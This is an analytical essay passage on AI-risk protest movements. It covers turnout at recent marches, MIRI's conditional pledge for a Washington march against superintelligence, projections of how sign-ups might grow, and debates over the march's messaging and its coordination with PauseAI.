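Protests in San Francisco have not grown in the same way. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds of people marched between AI companies' offices on 11 July, and the writer Robin Sloan, who was there, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". In September, while many supporters were joining PauseAI in Britain, only about two dozen people came to a rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The two events are not quite comparable, since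 the July march was on a Saturday and the September rally was on a Thursday morning, but they show that a first march of hundreds does not ensure a bigger second one.

The July march also weakens one of Raemon's arguments about location. He thought that a protest in San Francisco would have to ask companies to stop unilaterally, which made little sense to him. Stop the AI Race instead asked each chief executive to promise a pause if every other major company credibly did the same, much as MIRI asks people to promise to march if others do. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired this demand because companies could conceivably meet it. He noted that the Anthropic Institute had already written that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The march did not prompt that statement, but its demand was evidently close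 to at least one company's stated position.

Sloan would not have joined a march with the vague message "AI BAD", which supports Raemon's concern about protests that drift into general hostility to technology. There is some evidence of this drift. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported signs at the October walkout reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for the London march of 5 December, emphasized misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment rather than extinction. That march drew hundreds of people, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

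A broader message, however, can attract people whom MIRI's would not. In a speech at the February march in London, PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said that people with concerns as different as safety, labor and art had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down" (quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). Fournes thinks this variety is a reason for politicians to listen, while Raemon expects them to discount such a crowd. The Belgian experiment gives both views some support, since a mixed crowd can look united if everyone in it makes the same demand.

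The October walkout is also the closest thing so far to a test of protesting in many cities at once. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office, and dozens of students took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If the other sites were similar, the national total was probably in the low thousands. Dozens of people per site is far below the Tea Party's average of about a thousand, even though Irreplaceable had national partners such as the Women's March and National Nurses United.

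MIRI's target is therefore about 100 times the highest estimate for any protest in the table. A march of 10,000 would be ten times that estimate, and journalists could report it as a sign of rapid growth. The organizers' fear of sending the wrong message is a good reason to avoid a march of a few dozen people, but a much weaker reason to avoid a march of 10,000.

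## Sign-ups and reception

When Raemon posted *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* in February 2026, 711 people had pledged. By 31 May, the counter on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website stood at 1,056. Pledges had grown by roughly three or four a day since the post.

At a constant rate, the pledge would not reach 100,000 until around the end of the century or later. But two counts can't show what kind of growth lies behind them. The total also rose by 49% between February and May, and if it kept rising by 49% over every period of that length, the march would have its 100,000 pledges within four years:

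| Growth after 31 May 2026 | Date of the 100,000th pledge |
|---|---|
| Three or four pledges a day | Between 2098 and 2119 |
| 49% every three or four months | 2029 or early 2030 |
| 54 pledges a day | Mid-2031 |
| 271 pledges a day | Mid-2027 |

The second row concerns Raemon's hope that getting the total past 1,000 would make the march seem more plausible and so attract more pledges. The total passed 1,000, but the May figure probably comes too early to show whether this happened. At an even pace, the thousandth person would have pledged in mid-May, about two weeks before that figure. If most of the new pledges came right after Raemon's appeal, the total passed 1,000 sooner, but growth must then have been slow for the rest of the spring.

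The rate of sign-ups is some evidence that the pledge isn't snowballing. If the page opened when the book came out in September 2025, or later, people pledged at an average of more than four a day before Raemon's post, slightly faster than afterwards. Snowballing sign-ups would have sped up, though a slowdown isn't surprising for a page tied to a book, since most visitors probably come around publication. The Free State Project got its 20,000 signatures at just under four a day, so a pledge can succeed at this pace if its organizers are patient, but MIRI needs five times as many signatures.

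The May count also predates a large rise in public attention to AI risk. On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. PauseAI's British branch gained tens of thousands of supporters within days that month. If people pledged to march at that rate, the organizers would have their 100,000 within weeks, although joining a campaign online is much easier than promising to travel to Washington.

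On 31 May the notification list had 1,896 names, nearly twice the number of pledges. Raemon had suggested the list both to people who couldn't commit to an unknown date and to people who would come to a very similar march but disliked the details of this one. It is unclear whether the figure includes people who also pledged. Even if nobody did both, the two groups total 2,952 people, less than 3% of the number MIRI wants.

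### How hard MIRI has pushed

The total is low partly because MIRI has done little to recruit people. Raemon designed the page on the principle that "conditional kickstarters are cheap", since nobody has to organize anything until enough people sign. He aimed his post at readers who would "fairly obviously" come to a big MIRI march, and left people who were on the fence for later, in case MIRI decided to push hard. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many people MIRI could recruit if it tried.

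In its newsletter of 19 March, MIRI (2026) urged its supporters to buy opening-weekend tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that features Yudkowsky. It suggested that they host viewing parties or buy out whole theaters, and said it might help with the cost. It credited the same community with getting the book onto the New York Times bestseller list. The newsletter did not mention the pledge, though its readers were among the people most likely to sign.

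It did, however, advertise a march that Stop the AI Race was holding in San Francisco two days later to ask AI companies for a conditional pause. Soares planned to speak there, and the march had no minimum turnout. MIRI's staff were evidently willing to appear at a protest of unknown size, even though the organizers of the Washington march warn that small protests can send the wrong message. These positions are compatible if MIRI worries mainly about poor turnout at a march under its own name, but in that case a small march would endanger MIRI's reputation more than the cause.

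MIRI's budget suggests it had more money for outreach than the pledge's modest promotion implies. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. It gave three examples of people it wanted to hire for its communications team, none of whom would organize protests: someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses, someone to measure which arguments work, and someone to maintain relationships with allies. By March the team had grown from 5 people to 13.

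Much of the new effort went into commentary. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news service with daily digests and a podcast. The service covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes readers who come for those other subjects will become more willing to consider its view of long-term risks.

MIRI had about 1,000 pledges in May, and the pledge was still one of the two main actions on its get-involved page on 21 August. In September, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) opened *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, by offering 1,000 free e-books from MIRI and telling readers that "we need all hands on deck".

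In November, MIRI announced what looks like its most expensive attempt to reach strangers. LessWrong user rcc (2026) described it in *rcc's Shortform* as "Do Not Accept", MIRI's campaign with the creative agency Don't Panic. They planned to show a video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertising in New York. MIRI's chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence, and that the campaign would let people see "what they're being signed up for" and refuse. Cinema audiences include many people who have never heard of LessWrong or the book, and a march of 100,000 would need thousands of them. A count taken after the campaign would be much better evidence of public demand for the march than the May count, especially if MIRI asked viewers to pledge.

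One MIRI employee, answering questions about the fundraiser on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), said the institute likes to try "a bunch of different weird things" that each have a small chance of working. The pledge fits that description. But the employee also said that projects "pretty much only have a shot at all" when someone with a clear and ambitious vision owns them. By that standard, the pledge did not have much of a chance in February, because it seemed to lack such an owner. Raemon had only designed the page, and MIRI had not made the march a priority.

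### The dispute over "We believe"

The organizers write on the march page that "we believe" everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, and that they are "not exaggerating for effect". The passage comes from the book, where "we" means Yudkowsky and Soares, but on a page that asks people to sign up, "we" can seem to include the marchers.

This bothered a commenter on Raemon's post who agreed with the march's general direction and thought there was a decent chance they would join. They took the statement to imply a probability well above 50%, and put their own below that, though it might be higher under a strict definition of "current techniques". Another commenter had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, but suspected the wording would discourage many others who would rather nobody built superintelligence. They wanted the page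 to invite everyone who agrees with "Don't Build It".

Raemon accepted the criticism. Speaking for himself, he said the page should explain what the organizers believe and make clear that people might support the march for different reasons. The page still included the original statement on 31 May.

 

The statement affects who can honestly sign the pledge. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still want a treaty, since that is far worse than the risks people accept from other technologies. The best argument for keeping the statement is that MIRI demands a ban rather than lighter regulation because of its confidence, and it wants politicians to hear that. But the marchers could make the same demand without all sharing MIRI's estimate, so the objectors seem to be right.

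The same disagreement, which is years old, came up in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. A MIRI employee defended the institute's confidence by comparing superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, since people can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. A critic replied that it is reasonable to think superintelligence would be hard to make safe, but that MIRI makes the much narrower claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The critic said an AI might instead win and then make a deal with people, for example, or it might have no goals of its own and work as a tool. The employee warned against relying on what one can imagine.

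Raemon's alternative, "Build an Off Switch", would change the demand, because a government could prepare to stop AI development and then never stop it. That is a bigger step than changing the reasons for the demand. The new demand might attract people who think a ban is premature, but it could lose people who came for a treaty.

Sloan prefers an exact demand to a vague one, which suggests that any new demand should stay precise. Another marcher, who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. The same marcher had mixed feelings about the London protest of 28 February, which several groups jointly organized, and considers some common complaints about AI, such as its water use, "dumb". Two people are not much evidence, but a march with one narrow demand and a looser statement of beliefs could probably suit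 both marchers.

The march page calls for a ban on superintelligence only, but Raemon told LessWrong readers that the protest was "to ban AGI research". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. People who pledged after reading his post may have had a broader ban in mind than people who found the page through the book.

Newcomers may also misunderstand "superintelligence". rcc complained that MIRI's November campaign did not define the word, and said viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. To those viewers, a march to stop superintelligence could sound like a march against all AI. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, thought the term was fairly self-explanatory and that people who don't follow AI news would not have heard of Trump's rebranding.

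They also disagreed about how to persuade strangers. In rcc's view, the video made viewers feel that extinction would be bad, which they already knew, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Biddulph replied that many people respond better when emotion comes before arguments, and that films like *The Terminator* had already made the idea familiar. A third user, Seth Herd, thought any advertising was better than none, because an absence of ads suggests that few people care. A public counter at 1% of its target could also suggest that few people care.

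Commenters on Raemon's post also discussed how the march should look. One wanted flags, good chants and press releases, like those of ordinary marches, and proposed a stop sign as the flag. Another worried about that symbol because drivers stop at stop signs only briefly. Someone else drew flags with a raised hand, some in red and black, which reminded Raemon of a paramilitary army. He preferred the stop sign.

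### PauseAI and other campaigners

In February, one commenter found it odd that PauseAI did not appear to have endorsed the march or to be coordinating with MIRI. PauseAI had experience organizing protests, but the commenter knew of no such experience at MIRI and said it had been dismissive of marches and other mass messaging for many years. The commenter wondered whether one group thought the other was badly run, or whether MIRI was waiting for more pledges before asking for endorsements.

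The last explanation fits the evidence best. MIRI is unlikely to think PauseAI incompetent, because it recommends the group to its supporters as one of several organizations "doing similar work". The two groups also have similar aims. On the same page, MIRI calls for an urgent international pause on frontier AI development, which is nearly what PauseAI wants, and PauseAI DC has already marched in Washington for a treaty. MIRI was also willing to help other groups' marches, as it did by supporting the San Francisco protest in March.

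MIRI would gain local organizers by working with PauseAI, and a way to reach people who have not read the book. The partnership would also bring in supporters with other complaints about AI, and Raemon fears politicians would discount a march that mixed many causes. MIRI could limit that risk by asking partner groups to endorse only the treaty. Each group could then explain its own reasons to its members.

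A critic on the EA Forum doubted that MIRI could do this kind of work, saying that its leaders react angrily to disagreement and that this would be an even more serious problem in public advocacy than in research. Another reader in the discussion praised a MIRI employee's patient explanation of Yudkowsky's views and rated it at least as good as the communication of the institute's senior people. The critic later withdrew some recollections of old exchanges with Yudkowsky and a colleague as unreliable. The complaint is therefore weak evidence about how MIRI's staff would behave, but the concern is reasonable because filling a march of 100,000 would require MIRI to cooperate with many people who think it is wrong about how likely extinction is.
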